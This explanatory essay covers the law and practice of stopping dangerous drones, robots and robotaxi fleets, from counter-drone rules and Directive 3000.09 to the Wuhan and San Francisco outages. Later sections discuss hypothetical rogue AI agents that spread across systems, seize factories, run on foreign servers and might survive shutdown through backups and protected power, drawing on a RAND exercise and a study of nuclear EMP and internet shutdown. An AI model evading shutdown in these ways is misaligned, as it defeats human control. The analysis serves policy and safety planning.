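The Pentagon has since tried to speed up its own approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a directive that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the directive, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and one service's safety tests should count for the others. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of the guidance in November, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

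Delay is a risk when a drone is approaching a base. But the shot near Fort Bliss went wrong because nobody waited for the FAA, and air traffic controllers would not have learned about the laser from a faster approval inside the Pentagon. The department says the directive does not change the rules on operational use, so it must still coordinate with the FAA.

### The German ruling on shooting down aircraft

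Germany's constitution lets the government use the armed forces only for defence and for other purposes the constitution expressly permits. One of these is helping the federal states after a natural disaster or an especially serious accident. In January 2003, a man in a stolen motor glider circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank's tower. He landed safely, but parliament responded with an Aviation Security Act that let the defence minister order an aircraft shot down if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop the attack.

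On 15 February 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck that provision down. It held that shooting down a hijacked airliner would violate the passengers' right to life and human dignity, even if they would soon die anyway, because the state would be treating their deaths as a means of saving others. The judges also doubted that a minister could find out what was happening on board in the few minutes available.

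The court saw no violation of dignity or the right to life if the aircraft was unmanned or carried only the attackers. It still struck down the provision for those aircraft too, because it then read the constitution as barring troops who help the states in a disaster from using military weapons at all. In 2012 the full court relaxed that reading and allowed military weapons in exceptional situations of catastrophic proportions. In 2013 the court added that the whole federal cabinet must decide when a disaster affects more than one state, even in an emergency, though a cabinet could not meet in the 50 seconds available in the stadium drone case.

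The distinction depends on who is on board, not on who or what is steering. A pilotless air taxi with two passengers would raise the same problem as the airliner. The same logic would apply to blowing up a driverless car with a family inside to protect people in its path, though the ruling concerned only aircraft. The humanoid in the shopping centre, like the drone, has nobody on board, so the remaining constitutional concern is that debris or a missed shot might hit people nearby.

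A German bill to let the armed forces shoot down drones lapsed when the country held an early election in February 2025, and the next government introduced its own. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), the government did so because reports of illegal drones over critical infrastructure had risen clearly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and because soldiers helping the states against drones could not use equipment that acts on the drone itself. According to the bill published by the Bundestag, the defence and interior ministers also had to agree at the time before troops could help prevent a regional disaster.

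The Bundestag passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026, as the Bundesrat's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026) records. Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) reports that the governing conservatives and Social Democrats voted for it together with the far-right AfD, and that the armed forces can now take direct action against drones. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, approved it on 6 March. Stemmler (2026), in *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*, criticizes the law as the product of a panic that politicians and the media fed. The New Jersey sightings partly support his suspicion, since a rise in reports does not prove an equal rise in drones. But the law can be useful even if most sightings are mistaken, as long as soldiers confirm the target before they fire.

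An ordinary act cannot override the constitution, so the court's limits still apply. A drone carrying a bomb towards a full stadium could probably justify the use of military weapons. A camera drone over a power station would be a much weaker case for using them, and the states' police would normally have to deal with it.

### Runaway military aircraft

Three armed forces have destroyed, or appear to have destroyed, large drones of their own after losing control of them. On 13 September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The Reaper was on course to leave the country, so a crewed F-15E fighter fired a missile at it, and the drone came down in a remote part of the north. The Air Force confirmed all this at the time. Later accounts add that the missile destroyed the engine and that the operators then regained contact and steered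 the drone into a mountain.

On the evening of 4 May 2023, Ukrainian operators lost control of a Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 drone during a planned flight in the Kyiv region. Air defences shot it down over the capital after prolonged firing. Officials first described it as an enemy drone, but the air force later said it had destroyed one of its own, probably after a technical fault. Debris started a fire in a building, but nobody was hurt. A TB2 weighs up to about 700 kg, so each 1,000 metres of height gives it roughly 6.9 million joules of potential energy, about 700 times as much as the 10 kg drone has at 100 metres.

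The Russian case is less certain. On 5 October 2024, people near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine filmed one aircraft firing at another. The wreckage, which fell on Ukrainian-held ground, was from an S-70 Okhotnik, a jet-powered stealth drone that weighs about 20 tonnes. Russia had built only a few of them. Most analysts concluded that a Russian fighter had shot it down because its operators had lost control and did not want Ukraine to capture it intact. Russia did not confirm this, and the video does not show why the pilot fired. If the aim was to keep the drone from Ukraine, the shot only partly succeeded, because Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage.

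All three forces knew whose aircraft they were shooting at, an advantage a stadium guard rarely has. The American crew had time to act over mountains, while the Ukrainians had to fire above a city. Both did much better than the US jets at Palmdale in 1956, partly because guided missiles had replaced unguided rockets. The Americans and the Ukrainians had already lost radio control when they decided to fire, so it is risky to rely on a radio command as the only way to stop a military robot.

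### When a robot crosses a border

If the Reaper had flown on, it would have entered another country without permission. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires a state's consent before a pilotless aircraft flies over its territory, and a military drone needs permission as well. Entering without consent therefore violates the state's sovereignty, even if the drone only takes photographs.

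Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use of force, and whether the intrusion also counts as one depends mainly on what the robot does. Few lawyers would say that an unarmed drone uses force if it crosses a border and leaves. A drone that bombs a building clearly uses force, and so would a humanoid that another state sent to kill someone.

A state's control over its territory generally allows it to stop an intruding military drone without first establishing whether the intrusion was deliberate. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland during the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, and Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Poland called the intrusion deliberate, Russia denied aiming at Poland, and Belarus suggested that jamming had sent the drones off course. The law is less clear for civilian drones. The Chicago Convention requires states not to use weapons against civil aircraft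 in flight, but lawyers disagree about whether this rule protects aircraft with nobody on board.

Striking back at the launch site raises the question of self-defence, which Article 51 of the Charter allows only "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest forms of force, which it distinguished from lesser ones, such as a frontier incident, by their scale and effects. Fifty drones carrying explosives over a full stadium would almost certainly qualify, but one drone that injures a border guard probably would not.

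In *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law*, Fiveson (2020) applies this test to attacks on robots, such as Iran's shooting down of an American surveillance drone in 2019. He argues that an isolated attack on an unmanned machine could never be an armed attack, because nobody's life is at risk. If he is right, a state that destroys an intruding robot gives the sender no right to retaliate by force, even if destroying it was unlawful.

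Fiveson reads the cases too loosely to support his conclusion. In *Nicaragua*, the court's main ruling on armed attack rejected the United States' claim that it was defending El Salvador from Nicaragua. Fiveson instead presents the case as a refusal to treat American support for the Contra rebels as an armed attack. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the court rejected the American claim of self-defence against Iran partly because the United States had not proved who fired a missile and laid a mine. It also left open the possibility that mining a single warship could be enough to justify self-defence. The threshold may therefore be lower than Fiveson suggests, at least where a crew is at risk. The United States goes further, holding that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence.

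### Whose act it is, and how far a response may go

Before responding against another state, a government has to show that the attack was that state's act. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on attribution. A state is responsible for what its army and other organs do, even when they exceed their orders, and for private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. *Nicaragua* set a demanding standard for control. The United States had financed, trained and armed the Contras, but the court would not attribute the Contras' abuses to the United States without proof that it had effective control of the operations in question.

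A state can also be at fault for doing nothing. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the court held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. A state that knowingly lets a criminal use a drone in this way is responsible for its own failure to act, but this rule does not make the state legally responsible for the criminal's acts as if they were its own.

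Any force used in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. It is necessary only if peaceful means would not stop the attack, and proportionate if it is no more than is needed to stop the attack. Fiveson notes that a delayed response must aim to prevent further attacks, because otherwise it is a reprisal, which the law generally forbids. There is no agreed way to weigh the loss of machines against the loss of lives, and he asks how a government could justify killing five members of an armed group because the group had destroyed one drone.

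That problem is smaller when the robot is the attacker, because lives are at risk on the defending side too. The defender may also not need to harm anyone. If destroying the robots in flight ends the attack, bombing their owner's headquarters is unnecessary unless more robots are about to follow.

### A malfunction, a hijacking and an AI without a state

In March 2022, a malfunctioning Soviet-built Tu-141 drone weighing about six tonnes flew out of the war in Ukraine, crossed Romania and Hungary, and crashed in Zagreb, the Croatian capital. It damaged parked cars but hurt nobody. Croatian investigators found that it had carried a bomb, and both Russia and Ukraine denied launching it. The flight violated the sovereignty of three countries, any of which could have tried to shoot the drone down over its own territory. But nothing suggests that anyone had aimed it at Croatia, and one crash with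 no injuries falls far short of the scale of an armed attack. Striking a launch site would also have been unnecessary, since no further drones were coming.

When an army's drone strays, it is easy to attribute to the state once investigators know whose it was, because the army launched it. The state may still escape responsibility by pleading force majeure, which covers an irresistible event that made it materially impossible to comply with the law. The plea would fail if the state's own neglect had caused the event, for instance if it flew a drone with a known navigation fault.

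The owner's flag on a hijacked robot is misleading. Suppose hackers working from country B seize a drone that belongs to country A's army and crash it into a crowd in country C. Country A did not carry out the attack, though it may have secured the drone badly. Country B is responsible for the attack if its intelligence service directed the hackers. If they were ordinary criminals, B is responsible only for failing to stop them once it knew. If C strikes back early, it will probably hit A, the wrong country, because C can read the markings on the wreckage in minutes but may need months to trace the hackers. C's safest course in the meantime is to stop the machines themselves.

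If a rogue AI carried out an attack, there could be no state to blame, though no known attack has taken this form. If the AI controlled an army's own weapons, the army's state would probably be responsible, because it chose to deploy them and answers for its forces even when they exceed their orders. But the AI might instead run on rented servers in country B and direct delivery robots belonging to private companies in country C. Nobody would have instructed it to attack, and B's government might not know it was there. The rules for attributing an attack to a state would then not identify a responsible state, because they require a person or organisation acting on a state's behalf.

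Country C can still destroy or disable the robots on its own streets, but it is harder to say what it may do about the servers in B. It should first ask B to switch them off. B has good reason to agree, and action with its consent violates nobody's rights. The UN Security Council could also authorise force, since the Charter lets it act against any threat to the peace, whoever or whatever causes it. If B refuses and the Council is deadlocked, C has two possible legal arguments for acting anyway.

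### Self-defence against non-state actors, or necessity

| | Self-defence against a non-state actor | Plea of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | An armed attack | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest |
| Must there be an attacker? | Yes, though it need not be a state | No |
| Main limit | The response must be necessary and proportionate | It must be the only way, and must not seriously impair another state's essential interests |
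| Force on foreign soil | Some states claim the right | Probably not |
| Afterwards | The state must report to the Security Council | It may owe compensation |

Article 51 does not specify who must have carried out the armed attack. After 11 September 2001, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in resolutions about terrorism. In 2014 the United States told the UN that it could strike the Islamic State group in Syria because the Syrian government was unwilling or unable to stop the group's attacks. By analogy, C could argue that it may destroy the servers if B will not or cannot shut them down.

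Many states and lawyers reject this doctrine. B has attacked nobody, yet the bombs would fall on its territory, and the state that wants to strike decides for itself whether B is unwilling or unable. In a 2004 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another. A year later, in a case between Congo and Uganda, it avoided deciding whether self-defence also covers attacks by armed groups. The doctrine developed in response to such groups, whose members make plans and can be deterred or captured, and it is unclear whether a rogue AI, which is software with no legal personality, can commit an armed attack. Even if the doctrine applies, the state using force would have to show that it was necessary, which is hard when B's technicians could disconnect the servers within minutes.

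A state that pleads necessity does not have to identify an attacker. In 1967 the Liberian oil tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil before it reached the coast. The International Law Commission later cited the bombing as an example of how necessity might excuse an otherwise unlawful act. A fleet of robots controlled by an AI that no state directs is more like the drifting oil than like an army, because no state is behind the danger.

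The objections to necessity are at least as serious. Under the Commission's rules, a plea of necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, and most lawyers regard the ban on aggression as one. If necessity could justify an attack on foreign soil, any government could call its neighbour a peril and invade. The plea also fails if the state contributed to the danger, for example by ignoring warnings about robots it had allowed on its streets.

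Necessity is therefore a poor argument for bombing B's data centre, but a reasonable one for milder measures, such as sending the servers a shutdown command. Doing so without B's consent may violate its sovereignty, but it breaks nothing and falls well short of an invasion. C would have to show that B could not act in time and that the command would not shut down anything vital, such as a hospital's records. Self-defence is a better legal basis for a strike, but only after an attack on the scale that *Nicaragua* requires. Even then, striking a nuclear-armed state could cause a far worse disaster than the robots would.

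### Robots and civilians in armed conflict

Once an armed conflict exists, a different body of law governs each attack, and it protects people in ways that do not extend to machines. Soldiers may not shoot an enemy who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, and they must treat prisoners humanely. A robot is an object, so it cannot become a prisoner of war, and a soldier may destroy a damaged one lying on the ground if doing so still brings a military advantage.

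Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, an attacker may target an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. An armed robot on patrol meets that test, but a robot that delivers groceries is protected like any other civilian property until a fighter uses it to carry ammunition. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts much of this rule as customary law.

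People near the robot keep their full protection unless they take part in the fighting. The attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare them, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If an armed humanoid stops in a market, soldiers may have to wait until it walks into an empty street, or use a rifle instead of a shell.

This rule allows more harm than the test suited to police shooting down a drone over a stadium, where the debris must not hurt more people than the shot protects. Armed forces weigh civilian harm against military advantage, such as stopping an advance, and the two have no common unit. Some lawful attacks will therefore kill civilians whom a police officer could not lawfully have endangered. That is a strong reason not to treat a single dangerous robot in peacetime as an act of war.

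The law does not require soldiers to risk their lives to capture an enemy they could kill. If a robot makes the capture, the army risks only the robot, so Fiveson suggests that armies with robots that can do this may face pressure to capture more people and kill fewer. The argument does not apply to soldiers fighting robots, because they never have to spare a robot for its own sake, though capturing one intact can yield valuable evidence.

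### What Directive 3000.09 requires

An armed force can also prevent some of these emergencies by building weapons that it can switch off. The US Department of Defense sets out its policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The latest version that appears to be public is dated 25 January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

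The directive contains three requirements about stopping such weapons:

- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask the operator for further input.
- The controls must give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions.
- The Pentagon must design AI so that people can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

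Before the military fields a new autonomous weapon, senior officials must normally verify that these procedures are clear and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the design requirements.

The directive does not require a physical stop button, nor does it require every autonomous weapon to have an operator who monitors it and can intervene throughout. Weapons with such an operator form a separate category. An autonomous weapon that loses its radio link could therefore comply by ending its attack unaided, if its software detects that the weapon has exceeded its limits. The directive also excludes unarmed robots and software for cyber operations, so it would not cover even a heavy cargo robot running out of control on a base.

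Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* shows with an example how hard those limits are to apply. A commander sends a swarm of drones to strike a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. The requirement to stay within a set time and area would help if the commander had fixed both precisely. If not, the drones might continue an attack the commander no longer intended, with no visible malfunction to prompt anyone to deactivate them.

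The rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then to review it every year. As of mid-November, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated text. In a letter published by his office, Senator Gallego warns against shortening tests or weakening human judgement in a hurried revision.

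Some senators want to put the power to stop these weapons into law, which a defence secretary could not revise alone. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require human operators to keep a way to disengage or deactivate systems whose behaviour is unintended or illegal. That would include a weapon that does what its operator intended but breaks the law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a framework that would also require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of how the system chose its targets.

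The White House memorandum also affects who can stop a military robot. It directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. This protects troops from a supplier switching off their equipment during a battle, but it also means the maker can't disable a robot remotely if the military loses control of it. The remaining option may then be to shoot the robot down, as the American fighter crew did in 2009.

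## Shutting down many robots at once

The cars in a driverless taxi fleet run much the same software and rely on the same control service, so one fault can affect all of them at once. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous fault on any given day. If the faults are independent, one car fails about every ten days, and a recovery crew can deal with it. If the fault is in shared software, all 1,000 cars fail together once every 27 years on average. Both cases average 0.1 failures a day, but no city has enough recovery crews to deal with 1,000 cars at once.

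An intruder who takes over a fleet's servers may gain control of every robot connected to them. Robots can also infect each other directly, as the Unitree flaw disclosed in 2025 allowed. If the number of infected robots started at one and doubled every ten minutes, responders who took an hour to identify the problem would face 64 robots, and after 100 minutes there would be 1,024.

The same connections let a company stop or repair its whole fleet remotely. But an inadequate repair can leave every car with the same fault. In May 2026 Waymo, a driverless taxi company, recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. It sent out a software update, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November Waymo paused its San Francisco service because its cars were getting stuck in heavy rain, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service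 in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

### The robotaxi failure in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. Police blamed a "system failure" and said there were no injuries, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step into fast traffic, and local media reported that some spent nearly two hours inside. A column on the Chinese news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that other vehicles rear-ended several of the stopped taxis.

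The failure stopped roughly a tenth or a fifth of the Wuhan fleet, depending on which estimate of the fleet's size is used. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts it at more than 1,000 cars, while TechRadar's *I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me* gives more than 500. The stopped cars were enough to block parts of the city's main ring roads.

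Some passengers also had trouble getting help. One man needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which told him to stay where he was. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a safe place, according to Bloomberg's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). Another passenger got through within seconds of pressing the emergency button and walked away from the car. The difference suggests that the help line was working but had far too few staff to handle so many calls.

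According to the ifeng column, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers, which triggered a "minimum-risk" response of stopping on the spot. This is plausible, but it is not an official finding. Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its repairs by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). If the column is right, the cars responded to the lost connection as programmed. Stopping on the spot may be acceptable for one car in a quiet street, but it is dangerous when 100 cars do it on an elevated expressway.

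Recovery took about four months. Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April, and the government stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). In early August people could again order cars in three districts, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily describes a cautious return that avoided the busy city centre, and says users in one of the districts waited a long time without getting a car.

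Chinese officials have also drafted a mandatory safety standard for this kind of failure. The draft, completed in June, requires a driverless car to handle the situation with its own onboard system when communication is unstable or remote help fails. A car that meets this requirement could drive to the roadside without instructions. It would also be harder to stop by cutting its connection, so its maker would need to provide another way to stop it.

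### Too many requests for help in San Francisco

Waymo's fleet had a similar failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, although its cars kept their connection. A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and darkened the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) says the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests formed a backlog and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

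Such a queue grows quickly once requests come in faster than people can answer them. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If cars send 60 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute and reaches 600 cars after half an hour. The last of those cars will wait 15 minutes. The waiting cars also slow the traffic around them, which can cause other cars to send requests.

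City officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car could account for several stoppages. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone with it, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation.

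Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. It makes sense for a single car to request help when its software is uncertain, but Waymo had not prepared for hundreds of requests at once. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell city politicians how many remote workers it has for each car, so outsiders cannot calculate how large an emergency it could handle.

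San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had asked Waymo to remove its cars immediately, according to The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025). The request was not a legal order. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. TechSpot's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* reports that the cars were operating as before by Monday afternoon, two days after the fire.

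A fleet-wide command to pull over needs a separate channel so that it does not wait behind ordinary requests for help. Companies could limit the damage further by dividing a fleet of 1,000 cars into ten equal groups with separate servers and updating one group at a time. A bad update would then affect only 100 cars, though the last group would wait longer for an urgent fix. The stop command could still go to all ten groups at once.

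### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Waymo and Baidu still controlled their cars and wanted to get them off the road. RAND designed an exercise, called Robot Insurgency, about a much worse case, in which robots belonging to many owners attack at once and nobody knows who is directing them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise over two months starting in spring 2025.

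Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The participants were current and former officials, RAND analysts, and researchers from universities and other think tanks. They played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. In the table, "principals" are people who have held senior government posts.

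| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Of the 50 participants, 17 had government experience and 33 were analysts. The last group was the only one in which everyone had worked in government.

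The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world much like the present. It begins with a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. The participants do not know who is responsible, but they must advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack.

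The second half is set a week later. Investigators have established that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate with anyone, and their motives are unknown. The participants discuss what to do now and look back at the advice they gave before they knew this.

### Deciding before the attacker is known

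The participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require even closer cooperation with China, because both countries would have to lock down their networks quickly. A government cannot easily mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week could rule out the right response a week later.

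They therefore looked for measures that would be useful whoever was responsible: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless cars. These measures also leave more time to investigate. But the participants said that fear of another attack would push them to act more aggressively, so a government might not wait for the investigation's result.

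In every run, participants wanted to shut down machines that might be infected but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which machines were most at risk or how to take critical infrastructure offline safely. A selective shutdown would require knowing which robots are in the country, who can stop them and what depends on them. Without that information, the government would have to either leave dangerous robots running or also stop ambulances' navigation systems, warehouse robots and water pumps.

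Private companies hold much of the ability to stop these machines. Smith and colleagues note that any arrangement would have to include companies abroad, because the United States imports many of its robots. A foreign maker might be unable to tell whether an urgent request was genuine, or its own government might forbid it to help. Some participants wanted physical shutdown switches in the machines, since an attacker who controls the software could block a remote command. Two groups also worried about security and civil rights, because a government that can switch off everyone's devices could misuse that power.

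Participants in two runs disagreed about whether civilians should destroy robots. Some thought an attack on this scale might call for civil defence, with the public breaking machines that could be dangerous. Others replied that people would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis and could make the damage worse. The groups did not settle the question, but agreed that the government would need clear public messages either way.

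The objections are stronger while most robots are still harmless, because people would waste effort on the wrong machines and might get hurt. It would be better to first tell owners to switch off their own robots, unless someone depends on them, and tell everyone else to keep a locked door between themselves and any robots still running. Owners know where the switch is and need no legal defence for using it. Destroying a robot would remain a last resort for someone it is attacking.

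The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote it into the scenario. It also cannot show whether any response would work, because nobody shut down a real system, and the participants' low opinion of the government's abilities was only their judgement. The investigators in the story identified the attacker within a week because the script required it, so that is not evidence of how long it would really take. Fifty people, many chosen for their work on AI, are not a reliable guide to how a cabinet would act with lives at stake, and the researchers changed details of the scenario between runs. But four groups with different mixes of people all struggled to find a way to stop selected machines, so that is a sensible problem to work on first.

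### Emergency powers over fleets and networks

A regulator can stop part of a fleet by withdrawing the company's permission to operate. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Three cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no vehicles collided. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the order did not apply. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

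The order came six days after the cars entered the construction zone, and similar incidents had occurred in May. A six-day response may be fast enough for a recurring fault, but not for an attack. The order worked because Waymo still controlled its cars and chose to obey. If hijackers had taken over the fleet, the company would have had to regain control before it could comply.

No US law appears to give the government a general power to order the maker of any robot to shut down its fleet immediately. Several narrower powers could apply, depending on the machine and the emergency:

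| Power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| State permits for driverless cars, such as California's | Restricting or suspending a company's operations | Applies only in that state |
| Federal Aviation Administration emergency orders | Grounding a type of aircraft, including drones | Stops only operators who obey |
| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 12 | Asking a court to order the seizure or recall of an imminently hazardous product | Needs a court and excludes cars |
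| Communications Act, section 706 | Closing radio stations in a national emergency, and wired networks in a war or threat of war | Needs a presidential proclamation |

The Federal Aviation Administration used its emergency power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the airliner's second fatal crash. The agency could ground a model of delivery drone in the same way. The Consumer Product Safety Act might cover a humanoid robot sold for use at home, but probably not one made only for factories.

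Section 706 comes closest to giving the president power to shut down the internet, though Congress wrote it for radio and telephone networks and no president has used it that way. The president could close mobile phone masts after declaring a national emergency, but could close wired networks only during a war or the threat of one. A rogue AI with no state behind it might not count as either. A president who acted without a statute would have a weak legal case, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

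The US government also has a protocol from 2006, Standard Operating Procedure 303, for asking mobile phone companies to shut down service in a crisis. Officials wrote it after the London bombings of 2005, which had led authorities in New York to cut off phone service in road tunnels for fear of a bomb set off by phone. Much of the text remains secret, so the public cannot judge how quickly it works or what evidence it requires.

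Britain's powers are broader. Under the Communications Act 2003, a minister can have a network suspended or restricted to protect public safety or national security. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations, which could include an order to stop a fleet. These regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them.

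None of these powers directly binds a maker in another country. A government can ban imports or dealings with the company, but that does not stop a robot already on the pavement. Closing networks would also trigger every connected robot's lost-link behaviour at once. Thousands of cars like those in Wuhan might stop in the road, just as passengers lost the means to call for help. The maker could no longer reach any robots that kept operating, so it should send its stop command before anyone closes the network.

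AI companies are also working on ways to shut down their own systems automatically, and OpenAI aims for a fully autonomous procedure for severe problems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

### A nuclear pulse against a rogue AI

If a rogue AI had copied itself around the world, no single company or government could switch it off. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures the United States could try alone and at short notice if such an AI threatened humanity: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI that attacks the rogue one. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, because they would not reach every copy.

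A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces a pulse that induces voltages in wires on the ground. Vermeer concentrates on the fast first part of the pulse, which is the most dangerous to electronics. Its field can reach 50,000 volts per metre, so a wire 1 centimetre long could pick up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

which may destroy small components connected to it. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the field about tenfold, which would leave 50 volts in the same wire. Many electronic devices also have some protection against static electricity. Nobody can say how much equipment would fail without setting off a real pulse.

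One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area receives less than half the peak field. A field above 75% of the peak covers only about 100,000 km², equivalent to a circle with a radius of 178 km. The Earth has roughly 150 million km² of land. To cover a tenth of it with a strong field would take

(0.1 × 150,000,000) ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

This is a minimum, because it assumes the areas fit together without gaps or overlaps. If the areas were circles covering one continuous region, even the best arrangement would need about 21% more, or roughly 180. The explosions also could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover before another pulse in the same area can reach full strength.

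Fewer warheads would be enough if the AI depended on a few known data centres. But a government could then cut their power instead, with far less damage. A government would therefore be most tempted to use the pulse when nobody knows where the AI is, even though that is when it would take the most warheads and be least certain to work.

Robots could survive an electromagnetic pulse that cripples the society around them. A metal casing can shield a robot's wires, which are short and so pick up much less energy than power lines and long cables. A slower part of the pulse can also damage the electricity grid. The pulse would not directly injure people on the ground, but they would lose the power that runs water pumps, hospitals and telephones. They would have to fight the remaining robots without the computers and communications they need to coordinate.

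A robot that survived the pulse would still need recharging. A G1 runs for about two hours on a charge, so a blackout would soon stop it unless the AI had protected generators, solar panels or spare batteries. Vermeer is considering an AI that can maintain itself without people, and such an AI might well have prepared a power supply. It might also restore itself from backup copies. The attack makes sense only if it harms the AI's ability to act more than humanity's ability to respond, and nobody could be confident of that beforehand.

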